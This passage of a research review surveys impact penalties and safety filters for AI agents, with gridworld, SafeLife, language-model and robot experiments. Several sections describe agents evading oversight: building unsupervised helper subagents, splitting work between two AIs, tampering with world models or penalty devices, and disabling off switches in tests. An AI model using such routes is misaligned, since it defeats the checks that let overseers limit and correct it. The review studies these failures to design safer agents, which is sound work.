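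Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose calculations show that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably alter the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. A discount factor handles this example by giving almost no weight to an effect so far in the future. But the size of a change is still a poor guide to its importance, so someone has to choose the variables with human interests in mind.

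Vetoes are less vulnerable to this kind of chaos. A car's failure set does not include election results, and a car can brake to a stop long before its movements affect the weather.

### Damage that comes late or in small pieces

In another example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. Suppose the fall takes three seconds and the filter simulates two seconds ahead. If the filter compares physical features such as whether the vase is intact, it detects no damage, because the vase is still intact in both futures, the one where the agent drops it and the one where the agent does nothing. By the next second the vase is already falling in both futures, so a filter with the stepwise baseline never counts the damage.

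This result depends on the choice of measure. Relative reachability would register a loss immediately, because an agent that can't catch the vase can no longer reach any state where the vase is whole. The measure still needs no-op rollouts for the vase on the conveyor belt, since the agent could take that vase off the belt.

If the baseline is inaction from the start, the penalty comes too late to prevent the damage, although an agent in training can learn from the penalty.

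A short horizon instead makes a veto with a resting condition reject more actions. But it would still let a robot drop the vase if broken vases are not on the veto's list of failures.

An agent might also divide the damage into steps that look harmless. Suppose it drains a reservoir by 1% of its original contents at a time, and each step has a deviation of 0.01. A filter that blocks only actions with a deviation above 0.05 would let it empty the reservoir in 100 steps. If the reward penalized deviation instead, the penalties would add up to the same total as for draining the reservoir at once, so the agent would gain nothing by going slowly. A filter with a fixed limit could get the same protection by keeping a running total of the deviations.

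The problem is harder when each step is harmless without the others. Armstrong and Levinstein use such a combination on purpose. An asteroid is approaching the Earth, and a low-impact AI would not aim the laser that could deflect it, because saving the planet is a large effect. They therefore split the work between two AIs, Alice and Bob, who each calculate one of the laser's two coordinates and measure their own impact assuming the other is switched off. The laser misses if either coordinate is missing, so each output counts as low impact, even though the two together deflect the asteroid.

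The same method could aim a laser at a city. The method works only because each AI leaves the other out of its calculation. A filter that simulated the actual situation would count the whole effect against whichever coordinate arrived second, since that coordinate would decide whether the laser hit. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that their scheme fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other at work.

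They also worry that many low-impact AIs could together have a large effect. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but call this a patch. They write that repeated patching ends "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe", which may be before the design is safe.

### Helpers that keep working

A no-op policy stops the agent in the simulation, but other machines keep running. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong published a series of posts about agents that escape a penalty by building a helper, which he calls a *subagent*.

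*Appendix* gives the clearest example. An agent in a long corridor earns its reward when a robot reaches a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain devices that permanently enable a robot to teleport, which stands for becoming very powerful. The penalty depends on how quickly the agent could reach a red button accessible only by teleporting. The agent starts two moves from the nearest device. With a high penalty weight, it zigzags down the corridor so that the nearest device is always two moves away. Up to this point the penalty works as intended.

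Armstrong then gives the agent the parts for a helper. The agent stays two moves from a device while it builds, so its own ability to reach the red button doesn't change. When the helper is ready, the agent does nothing for the rest of the episode, which never incurs a penalty under the stepwise baseline. The helper walks into an alcove, gains the power the agent had avoided, and teleports to the blue button. The agent benefits from this if walking to the button would take three turns longer than building the helper.

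#### Whether rollouts expose the helper

A simulated no-op rollout should show what the helper does, since the helper keeps working during it. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains that this may not be enough because the penalty covers only the agent's own ability to reach its auxiliary goals. The agent can program the helper to keep that ability constant and otherwise act without restriction.

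Other rollout policies make the problem worse, except for a rollout of the agent's actual policy, where the helper sees the same behavior in the simulation as in reality. If the simulated agent follows a policy that the real agent does not, the helper can wait until the real agent departs from it. According to *(In)action rollouts*, the helper then has almost no further restrictions. Changing the rollout policy is one way to let the jumping agent land, so that repair could give a helper more freedom.

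The deviation measure matters as well. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that a helper defeats every measure under the stepwise baseline, including one that compares billions of variables. This seems too sweeping for a filter with long no-op rollouts. When the agent switches the helper on, the filter compares a simulated future containing everything the helper goes on to do with one in which the machine stays idle. A measure based on air pressure and share prices would register the difference, unless the helper waited to act until after the rollouts ended. The same post concludes that if the baseline is inaction from the start, a helper gives the agent no advantage against measures that don't refer to the agent itself.

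#### Limits on gains in power

A helper built by the agent particularly weakens the penalty for becoming more capable, which is meant to keep the agent from accumulating power. In the main example of *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, the agent is penalized if it comes within eight squares of a red button, so it takes a winding corridor to its goal in 28 turns. A helper can take the direct route, right past the button, in 9 turns while the agent stays at a distance. Building the helper is therefore worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns.

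The agent benefits only if it gives up control of the helper. If the helper would press the red button on the agent's order, the agent would be more able to get the button pressed, and the penalty would increase.

A limit on losses is harder to evade. Suppose the helper can move only if the agent gives it the agent's own legs. The agent can no longer reach the red button, so it incurs a penalty for the lost ability. It can avoid the penalty by building an obedient helper that could press the button on command, but it can't use a helper to become weaker than the penalty allows.

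To include the helper's abilities in the measure, the filter would first need to recognize a helper. Armstrong's comparison is a boulder that the agent has set rolling past the red button. There is no sensible answer to what the boulder could achieve if it decided to turn. The agent doesn't need a helper either. If it makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can go straight past the red button without ever gaining the ability to press it. This works because the penalty depends on what the agent could do later, which the agent can change by restricting itself.

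Naiff and Goel add that the agent could persuade a person to act for it. They also doubt that limits on losses would restrain a very powerful agent, which might do great damage and still keep all the abilities that the penalty protects. A commenter on *Appendix* accepts the example but points out that it implicitly gives the agent extra abilities, such as writing arbitrary programs for another robot. The argument therefore has little relevance to a cleaning robot that can only move and push, but more to agents that write software.

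A veto filter treats the helper as part of the environment. If the helper would cause a listed failure within the horizon, the filter rejects the action that switches it on. The filter doesn't compare this future with a second one, so the failure can't be cancelled out. The fallback policy may still be inadequate, because braking the agent to a stop doesn't stop the helper. The agent is truly at rest only if nothing the helper does later can lead to a failure.

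### Good changes and other people's choices

A penalty on change can discourage improvements that nobody thought to request. Lindner and colleagues imagine the AI in their chemical plant discovering a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. People would want it to do so, but the penalty gives it a reason not to. A designer can choose auxiliary goals that reflect human values, so that a cleaner atmosphere counts differently from a poisoned river. But the designer must then specify what people value across many situations, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

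Armstrong and Levinstein reply that people can usually describe the benefit they want, even if they can't list every danger. The designer can then exempt that benefit from the penalty. In their example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a random draw selects one. The owners later announce whether their stock did better than all the others. The penalty compares futures with the AI on and off, but only those in which the owners announce success. The owners get rich either way, so the profit adds nothing to the penalty, but any other influence the AI has on the world still counts.

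This works for a benefit that could have happened by luck. An earlier version exempts the AI's message, and Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the message's content could then be dangerous.

#### Who is responsible for a reaction

Some researchers call a penalty *clingy* if it encourages the agent to interfere with changes other people make. Comparison with a no-op future removes that incentive when people would have made the changes anyway, but their reactions to the agent still count against it. Suppose the agent moves a vase from a high shelf to a side table, and a visitor picks it up to admire it and drops it. In the no-op future the vase is still on the shelf, so the whole loss counts against the agent.

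If the filter counts people's reactions as part of the agent's impact, the agent has a reason to control people, for example by locking a visitor out. If the filter ignores those reactions, the agent can get people to do the damage for it. A designer might try to exempt only free decisions, but would then have to specify how much persuasion or pressure makes a decision unfree, which no formula based purely on the size of a change can settle.

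One defense of counting reactions is that locking someone out is itself a large change, so the agent should prefer to leave people alone. Whether it counts as a large change depends on the measure. Relative reachability covers the states that the agent can reach, and locking a door may leave all of them reachable while removing many of the visitor's options.

People may also react to the AI's mere existence. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that news of anything the AI did could influence economic policy and the future development of AI. If so, there may be no penalty weight that allows useful work, because every visible action has a large effect. They suggest hiding whether the AI is on. A person or a simple chatbot shares its sealed box and sends a message if the AI is off, so a coherent message no longer shows that the AI is on. But without an exemption for the desired benefit, the AI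 would do best by imitating the chatbot perfectly.

### Plans that exploit errors in the world model

If a cleaning robot's world model has no variable for scratches on the floor, dragging a box and carrying it lead to the same simulated future. Dragging is quicker, so the robot learns to drag. It can learn this without intending to deceive the filter, because training favors any plan that earns a high reward and avoids the penalty.

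An agent that searches for the best plan can often choose a harmful one even if the filter rarely makes errors. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans, 100 of which are harmful, and the filter detects each harmful plan with a probability of 99%. On average, one harmful plan gets through. An agent that chose at random among the accepted plans would pick it about once in 900 attempts. But if harmful plans score higher than harmless ones, an agent that chooses the highest-scoring accepted plan will pick a harmful one whenever any gets through, which happens 63% of the time if the filter's errors are independent.

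This affects vetoes as well as penalties. A poor fallback policy makes a veto too strict, while a danger missing from the world model makes it too lenient, as the wrong brake value did on the wet road.

Armstrong and Levinstein hope that using a huge number of variables will make such errors hard to exploit, but they concede that an extremely powerful AI might take control and set the variables to any values it chose. The penalty therefore has to work earlier, while the AI is still deciding what to do.

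An AI that calculates its own penalty could alter the calculation. Naiff and Goel observe that it has an incentive to change its world model so that its plans appear to have little impact. Ordinary learning could also be a problem if the meaning of "impact" in the revised model no longer matched what people mean by it. Armstrong and Levinstein consider the argument that an AI committed to low impact would protect its own estimates, but don't find it fully reassuring. For instance, if the formula refers to the output of a particular device, the AI can modify the device.

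Keeping the world model outside the agent's control would prevent tampering, but the agent could still find plans whose effects the model predicts incorrectly. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could serve as a signal to ask the designer for guidance. That would help with the carbon dioxide, where the filter detects a large change but cannot determine whether it is good. The scratched floor would not trigger a request, because the filter detects no change there.

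## Experiments with penalties in simulated worlds

A penalty can fail when its world model is wrong, but researchers have rarely given an agent a flawed model to see how much protection remains. Most controlled tests of penalties date from 2018 to 2020 and took place in *gridworlds*, small simulated worlds made of squares, usually with a simulator that was always right. These tests were meant to show what behavior each formula encourages. A gridworld may have only a few dozen states, so an agent can learn a nearly optimal policy. If it then does something unwanted, such as pushing sushi off a conveyor belt, the cause is the formula rather than a bad forecast or unfinished training.

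### Three baselines and three measures

In a 2018 paper, revised in 2019, Krakovna and colleagues tested every pairing of three baselines (starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction) with three deviation measures (unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility). Their agent used tabular learning, which stores separate values for individual states instead of estimating them with a neural network. It trained for 10,000 episodes, without exploring in the last 1,000. A perfect model supplied the results of no-op actions, and the researchers repeated each test with 20 random seeds.

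The hidden score runs from 0 for the unsafe behavior to 1 for the desired one. The researchers tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one with the best hidden score, so a penalty that scored 0 had failed at all eight.

In the sushi world, an agent without a penalty left the dish alone most of the time and scored 0.8. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility lowered the score to 0. Both routes to the goal are equally long, so even a tiny penalty can determine which one the agent takes. Unreachability avoided this problem only because the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, which keeps the penalty at its maximum and gives it no influence. With the other two baselines, all three measures scored close to 1.

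In the world where a vase rides on a conveyor belt, the agent scored 0.98 without a penalty. Under the inaction baseline, most penalties lowered the score to 0 because the agent put the rescued vase back. The agent avoided this with the unreachability penalty when the time needed for a reversal was ignored, and with the relative reachability penalty when, in addition, only losses were counted. With an attainable utility penalty that counted only losses, the agent avoided it only some of the time, probably because the learning had not converged. Every penalty passed with the stepwise baseline.

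The agent did well in the sushi and vase worlds without a penalty, so those worlds test whether a penalty introduces bad behavior. Only the box world tests whether a penalty prevents damage the agent would otherwise do. There the agent without a penalty scored 0, and so did every agent with the magnitude-insensitive unreachability measure. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline.

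### The off switch

Krakovna and colleagues also used a world in which the episode ends before the agent can reach its goal unless the agent disables an off switch. Under the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties applied only to losses. It left the switch alone when they applied to gains as well as losses, as expected from the argument for penalizing gains.

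The result depends partly on how the test represents a shutdown. The researchers note that the pattern doesn't hold in a different gridworld, where the interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. They also had no results for the stepwise baseline, because their way of calculating rollouts assumed a deterministic world and this one wasn't deterministic.

Turner and colleagues, who designed the off-switch world, filled that gap in their 2019 paper. They used five gridworlds, each with a different side effect to avoid:

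- wedging a box in a corner
- bumping into a person who paces back and forth
- disabling the off switch
- rescuing a vase from a belt and then putting it back
- blocking a pallet on its way to a person

The agent earned 1 point for completing the task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 points for the side effect. In the off-switch world, the agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best possible outcome is to fail the task.

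The full method planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. It compared two no-op rollouts by how well the agent could still pursue 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. The researchers then changed one design decision at a time and included relative reachability for comparison.

| Agent | Box | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
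| Learned values, no rollouts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Penalty on losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The second row is the best experimental evidence that rollouts matter. Without rollouts, the agent did as well as it did with the full method in four worlds but disabled the off switch, as the earlier calculation for a delayed shutdown predicts. Rollout length made no difference as long as the rollout covered the relevant events.

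The third row seems to contradict Krakovna and colleagues, who found that every penalty with the starting-state baseline kept the agent from disabling the switch. The difference may be due to the penalty weight. Turner and colleagues used a weight of 0.67 and report that their agent left the switch alone only at weights above 1. Krakovna and colleagues chose their weights, which went up to 300, by looking at the hidden score. A designer without such a score could easily have ended up with an agent that disables its off switch.

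The table is weaker evidence that attainable utility is a better measure than relative reachability. The relative reachability agent used the inaction baseline and penalized only losses, and either choice is enough to cause a failure. Turner and colleagues expect it to pass all five tests with their baseline and a penalty on all change. More surprisingly, the attainable utility method needed few auxiliary goals. In the box world, five random goals were enough, though none was chosen with boxes in mind. This supports the idea that serious damage interferes with many goals at once, at least in a world with very little in it.

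### What a baseline policy adds to future tasks

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward, which the agent receives for tasks it could still do later, both with and without a baseline policy. They set the weight with their more practical rule, which doesn't use the hidden score. They required the agent to earn its full task reward, or at least 90% of it when a neural network estimated the future-task values.

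The worlds were the sushi restaurant, a room with a vase on the shortest path, the box world, and two versions of the puzzle game Sokoban. In the Sokoban worlds the agent collects coins and can save time by pushing boxes against walls, where they get stuck. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode, over 10 random seeds for the exact calculation and 50 for the network.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
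|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No result |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No result |
| Future tasks, network, no baseline policy | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, network, with baseline policy | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

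The baseline policy stopped the exact agent from taking the sushi and nearly stopped the other one. It had no measurable downside in the other worlds, where nothing moves unless the agent moves it. The drawbacks are that someone has to supply a suitable baseline policy, which the paper leaves to future work, and that the agent has to track where that policy would have led.

The exact method also scaled poorly, running out of memory with three boxes. The network could handle that world, but it only approximated the calculation. Even with a sound formula, its agent still caused about a third as many side effects as an agent with no auxiliary reward.

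This experiment also comes closest to testing an imperfect simulator. The agent modeled the no-op action by recording what happened when it did nothing. For states where it had never tried that, it assumed that nothing would change. The results were similar to those with an exact model. This is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding, because the assumption is correct in four of the five worlds.

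### SafeLife

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) observes that work on side effects had generally stayed within simple gridworlds, where the calculations often take little compute. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. A small disturbance can spread, and an agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it. Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that relative reachability and attainable utility would need further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

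In 2020 Turner and colleagues adapted attainable utility to SafeLife, whose worlds have billions of possible states. Learning separate values for dozens of random goals was no longer practical, so they used one goal that came from the agent's own observations:

1. The agent moves at random for 100,000 steps and records what it sees.
2. An *autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, reduces each view to a single number. This number becomes the reward for the auxiliary goal.
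3. A second network spends a million steps learning how much of this reward the agent could earn after each possible action.
4. The agent then trains on its real task. The penalty is the difference between the learned value of its action and that of doing nothing.

The method uses learned values instead of a simulator, so it no longer compares two explicit futures. Experiments in SafeLife therefore can't show what happens when a simulator mispredicts those futures.

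The agent had to create gray cells in marked areas or remove red ones. It earned no reward for fragile green patterns, and the side-effect score measured how far these patterns ended up from where they would have been if the world had evolved without the agent. The researchers adjusted the method's settings on one task and then used them on all four tasks. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

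| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create gray cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create gray cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The size of the improvement is uncertain. When the researchers retested the same settings on the first task, with three randomly generated sets of worlds, just over half of the side effects remained and the reward was 98% of the unpenalized agent's. Their data suggest that the results depend considerably on which worlds the generator produces. When they tested agents in the worlds where the agents had trained, side effects tended to increase with the number of training worlds, although even the worst settings they tried caused fewer side effects than training without a penalty.

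A penalty increased the reward on two tasks, which is also odd. Turner and colleagues suspect it made those tasks easier to learn, perhaps by giving the agent useful feedback along the way. If so, some of the benefit may have little to do with preserving the agent's options.

A cruder penalty on the distance from the starting state led to fewer side effects than the attainable utility penalty on the second and third tasks, but also to a lower reward. The worlds in those tasks are mostly static, so the agent causes almost every change from the starting state. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually received no reward. The known weakness of the starting-state baseline therefore also appears in a much larger world, and static tests can hide it.

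One auxiliary goal worked well, but four or eight did worse, which was the opposite of the effect in the gridworlds. The researchers could not fully explain why. The source of the goal also mattered. A randomly generated goal that bypassed the autoencoder cut side effects by 48% on the fourth task but achieved little on the others.

### Newer gridworlds

Interest in such tests then faded, but a few recent papers have reused the idea. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes its scenario from a Chinese story about a boy, Sima Guang, who smashes a water vat to save a child trapped inside. The agent moves around a 7-by-5 grid, earns a reward for reaching a goal quickly, and can smash adjacent vats. The penalty uses the stepwise inaction baseline and random auxiliary goals, and counts only losses. As in SafeLife, learned values replace the rollouts.

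A second term rewards the agent for helping others by applying the same learned values to another person's position. An agent that walks into a vat gets stuck, so it learns that being inside one leaves it unlikely to achieve most goals. The term then rewards it for getting someone else out.

The researchers tested six versions of the world with six random seeds each. In the simplest one, which had no trapped person, the penalty raised the share of vats left intact from 4% to 99.5%. In a C-shaped world it raised the share only from 50% to 67%.

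The penalty had a very different effect when someone was inside the vat. In the simplest such world, an agent with neither the penalty nor the second term rescued the person 98.7% of the time, but only because the vat stood on its shortest route. Adding the penalty reduced the rescue rate to 0.3%, which illustrates the objection that penalties discourage beneficial changes. Also adding the second term, which specified another thing that people value, raised the rate to 99.8%.

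Once the second term was in place, the penalty added little in the worlds with a trapped person. In the one that required a detour to avoid smashing an extra vat, 56% of the vats survived without the penalty and 52% with it. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds are too simple to represent real moral choices.

Overman and Bayati used a gridworld to compare a fixed penalty weight with their method of adjusting the weight after each action. An agent crosses a grid where eight species live, and harm is the number of animals in the square it enters or stays in. Animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. For each season, both agents started from the same snapshot of the world and moved for 70 steps.

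In summer, the agent with the fixed weight did 88 units of harm and stood still for up to 24 steps at a time. The agent with the adjustable weight did 61 units and never waited longer than 14 steps. In winter, the fixed-weight agent did less harm, 19 units against 55, but the adjustable-weight agent explored nearly twice as many squares. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off because there are fewer animals per square in winter, but the harm figures already reflect that. Over both seasons, the adjustable-weight agent did slightly more harm, 116 units against 107. The comparison shows that the method responds to changing conditions, but not that it is safer overall.

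The setup also departs from the assumption of a harmless baseline action, which the method's guarantee requires. The baseline action here is to stay put, and the harm formula counts this as harm whenever there are animals in the agent's square.

### Penalties on language-model agents

No one appears to have published an experiment that penalized a language-model agent based on two simulated no-op futures. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects by evaluating their behavior, for instance with simulated tools, rather than by training them to avoid harm.

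The nearest equivalent is another test by Overman and Bayati. They applied their overseer-based penalty to two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of interactive stories with moral dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how much each available choice would help it succeed in the game. Five overseers, all running the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the same choices on criteria such as honesty and harm. The researchers ran each setting ten times for 100 steps.

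In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the unrestricted agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and earned 54 points. With a target of 10%, the rate fell to 10.9% and the score to 49. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the score 39.5. The 10% target reduced the score by a larger proportion in *Pendragon Rising*, from 435 to 332, while lowering the violation rate from 30% to 8.2%. In a separate test on programming tasks, the rate of accepted sabotage also stayed close to the chosen targets.

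The adjustable weight therefore worked as designed, but the games were a lenient test of the penalty itself. The baseline action was always the choice with the fewest violations, measured by the same kind of count later used to judge whether the agent had done wrong. The filter was thus given the safest option before it consulted the overseers. In most real situations nobody could supply such a baseline, and finding the harmful consequences would be the difficult part.

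Other researchers penalize a specified harm directly. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents grant each other favors that can damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favors reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% among favors designed as traps. It also made the agents less helpful, reducing the share of favors they granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The penalty has the same purpose as the older work on side effects, but the researchers had already decided which damage to count, so the result is not evidence that comparing two futures would have revealed that damage.

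## Experiments on robots

The safety proof for a veto assumes correct predictions. A gridworld agent can meet this assumption with a perfect simulator, but a robot's world model always differs somewhat from the real floor, motors and objects. Tests on hardware show how much protection remains when the predictions are only roughly right.

### Walking robots and a simulated adversary

Engineers can compute the least restrictive filter for systems with up to about six variables, but describing a walking robot's motion takes 30 to 50. Earlier filters for legged robots used simplified models that are accurate only near a normal gait. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu et al., 2024) used a full model with 36 state variables and 12 control variables.

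They also wanted to avoid the cost of covering every possible disturbance with a forward-reachable set. In earlier work that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a filter of that kind overrode the agent about five times as often as the least restrictive filter did. Their *gameplay filter* replaces the set with a single simulated contest between a fallback policy and an adversary, which learn by playing against each other as in the method of Hsu and colleagues. The fallback policy tries to reach a stable stance, while the adversary applies a force of up to 50 newtons (N) to the robot's torso, roughly the weight of 5 kg. During training, each contest gets a score:

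score = max over times t of min [ ℓ(t), lowest g up to t ]

The margin to failure, g, is negative once the robot has fallen, and ℓ is zero or more when the robot is in a stable stance. A score of zero or more therefore means the robot reached a stable stance without falling first.

At run time, the filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, with the adversary attacking throughout. It accepts the action if the robot wins. In principle, one rollout is enough if the adversary has found the worst possible attack, because a recovery that succeeds against that attack also succeeds against every other.

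Nguyen and colleagues pulled on a Spirit S40, a four-legged robot, as it walked to a goal. They also had it walk over uneven ground, which their simulator did not include. They counted it as a fall if any part other than a foot touched the ground. For comparison, they ran a filter that used a learned safety value without a rollout.

| Spirit S40 | Gameplay filter | Learned safety value | No filter |
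|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a fall, pulling | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Pulls withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Time steps overridden, pulling | 17% | 10% | – |
| Runs without a fall, uneven ground | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Time steps overridden, uneven ground | 19% | 22% | – |

The three pulls that toppled the robot with the gameplay filter were all stronger than the 50 N used in training. On uneven ground, the two filters intervened about equally often, so the gameplay filter did not do better simply by intervening more. Successful runs with it took about two and a half times as long as those without a filter. Ten runs are too few to establish a low failure rate, since a robot that fell in 26% of runs would have a 5% chance of completing ten without a fall. Nguyen and colleagues caution that they could not reproduce exactly the same pulls for each controller,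 so the comparison is rough.

The second robot, a Unitree Go2, came with the manufacturer's walking controller, which is a harder standard to beat. The gameplay filter prevented a fall in 8 of 10 runs and the built-in controller in 7. Both withstood every pull in the five runs where the force stayed within 50 N. When the task controller ran without the filter, the robot fell in all ten runs, so the filter made a poor controller about as stable as a good commercial one.

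Training against an adversary produced a better fallback policy than training with random disturbances. On the S40, the adversarially trained fallback network withstood pulls of at least 100 N from every angle tested, while a network trained with random disturbances withstood only 43 to 72 N.

However, even a trained adversary can miss the worst attack. In simulation, Nguyen and colleagues trained new adversaries, each to defeat one controller, and ran 1,000 contests per pairing. The robot with the gameplay filter avoided falling in 84 to 89% of contests against random disturbances, but in only 3% against the adversary trained to defeat that filter. Real disturbances are unlikely to be so precisely targeted, but the result shows that the filter's own adversary had missed many effective attacks. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their method should not be relied on alone in systems where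 a failure would be catastrophic.

They also tested, again in simulation, whether requiring a resting condition helped. With a horizon of only ten steps, the filter that required a stable stance still prevented every fall, though it intervened more often. At short horizons, a version that required only that the robot not fall within the horizon caused more falls than the task controller alone.

They defend worst-case filtering by arguing that how much it restricts the robot depends on the range of disturbances the designer chooses. They point out that an elevator certified for 300 kg must carry every load up to that weight, not just 95% of them. By the same standard, a robot built for pushes of up to 50 N should withstand every push in that range. The five-fold increase in overrides came from covering the disturbances with an overly large set of predicted states, so a more precise calculation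 could reduce it without narrowing the range.

### Recoveries imagined from camera images

Physics engines work well for rigid legs on a floor but are much less useful for a bag of candy, because it is hard to specify the position of every piece or the behavior of the soft bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) instead train a neural network as the world model, using camera images, in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. The network compresses each image into a *latent state*, a list of numbers, and predicts how an action changes that state. A second network learns from labeled images which latent states are failures.

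The filter then learns a safety value V for each latent state z:

V(z) = min [ ℓ(z), max over actions of the average V(z′) ]

This is the safety value used in earlier filters, except that the failure classifier ℓ replaces a measured distance and the value is averaged over the next states z′ that the model predicts. Most of the simulation happens during training. At run time, the filter simulates only one step and accepts the action if the value of the resulting state is high enough. The learned value replaces a simulation of the rest of the recovery.

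Nakamura and colleagues first tested this approach on a simulated car with only three state variables, for which they could calculate the exact safe set. They scored each filter with F1, which combines missed dangers and false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither. The filter that used images scored 0.982, and one that was given the car's true position scored 0.984. The image-based filter wrongly classified 0.5% of all states as safe. Its fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where a collision was avoidable.

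A harder simulated task required a robot arm to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one sequence, the filter detected at step 14 that the blocks could no longer be saved, and they had fallen by step 28. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share of trials with a fallen block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. This improvement is useful, but the result is far from that of the near-perfect monitor in the car test.

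The hardware test used a Franka robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The arm's controller had learned from 100 demonstrations with a closed bag, so it had not learned to avoid spills. The filter's training data included 150 demonstrations in which candy spilled. Without the filter, the arm spilled at least one Skittle in 11 of 15 runs, often emptying most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled candy in 4 of 15 runs, losing a single Skittle in three of them and 12% of the bag in the fourth.

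The same filter also worked when a person steered the arm by remote control. It blocked a sharp upward pull on the closed end of the bag, slowed a side-to-side movement, and did not intervene when the person held the bag by its open end. A rule against lifting the bag could not have distinguished these cases. The filter had already been exposed to many spills, so the experiment shows that it can prevent a familiar kind of accident, but not that it can prevent one nobody anticipated.

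### Dangers the model has never seen

Missing training data can make a learned filter too strict or too lenient. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the car's world model without any right turns, the filter rejected states from which only a right turn could avoid a crash, because the model could not predict that recovery. If the training data instead lack examples of a danger, the model may predict a harmless outcome and the filter may accept a dangerous action.

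*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) finds that latent filters can confidently classify risky but unfamiliar situations as safe. They may miss new hazards and even fail to prevent known ones, because unfamiliar situations make the model's predictions unreliable in general.

To address this, Seo and colleagues use the model's *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty that comes from having too little relevant data. They set a limit on it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates a threshold on held-out examples. The filter adds the uncertainty to the latent state and avoids both known failures and excessive uncertainty, so it can intervene before the robot reaches a situation where the model's predictions are unreliable. They report that, in simulation and on a Franka arm, the filter detected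 potential dangers early and chose safe, familiar actions.

The method is more cautious when the model is uncertain, so it works only if the model is uncertain when its predictions are wrong. It also discourages harmless actions that the training data did not cover.

A robot could sometimes resolve its uncertainty by testing its environment. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues, 2025) considers two robot arms that pass a box of unknown weight and friction between them. The method simulates the whole handover once with typical values, then identifies the moments when the grip is closest to slipping or a motor is closest to its limit. It recalculates only those moments for 2,304 combinations of mass and friction. If the risk is too high, the robot can cautiously probe the box to learn more about it. Johansson and colleagues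 tested the safety calculation only in simulation. Their simulation follows the robot's proposed policy, and they leave designing a fallback policy to others.

### Robots among moving people

Moving obstacles can make a previously safe recovery unsafe. The filter in *Policy Library CBF* repeats its parallel rollouts with the latest obstacle positions and predicted movements. If no policy in the library passes, a separate contingency controller takes over. The filter had no failures in the paper's highway simulation.

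The developers tested the filter on a wheeled rover among pedestrians and on a small drone they had built. The drone avoided moving obstacles that existed only in software, so a wrong decision could not cause a collision. The tests show that the filter can control real machines in real time. The evidence that several fallback policies prevent more failures than one comes from the simulations, where the developers compared the filters directly. The method also assumes that the robot has correctly identified the free space around it, which virtual obstacles do not test.

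In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to play a game against a human opponent, who is harder to predict than a pedestrian. The attacker must reach the other end of a small field, and the robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Its filter uses a learned safety value and a fallback policy trained against an adversary, so it does not run a full rollout for each decision.

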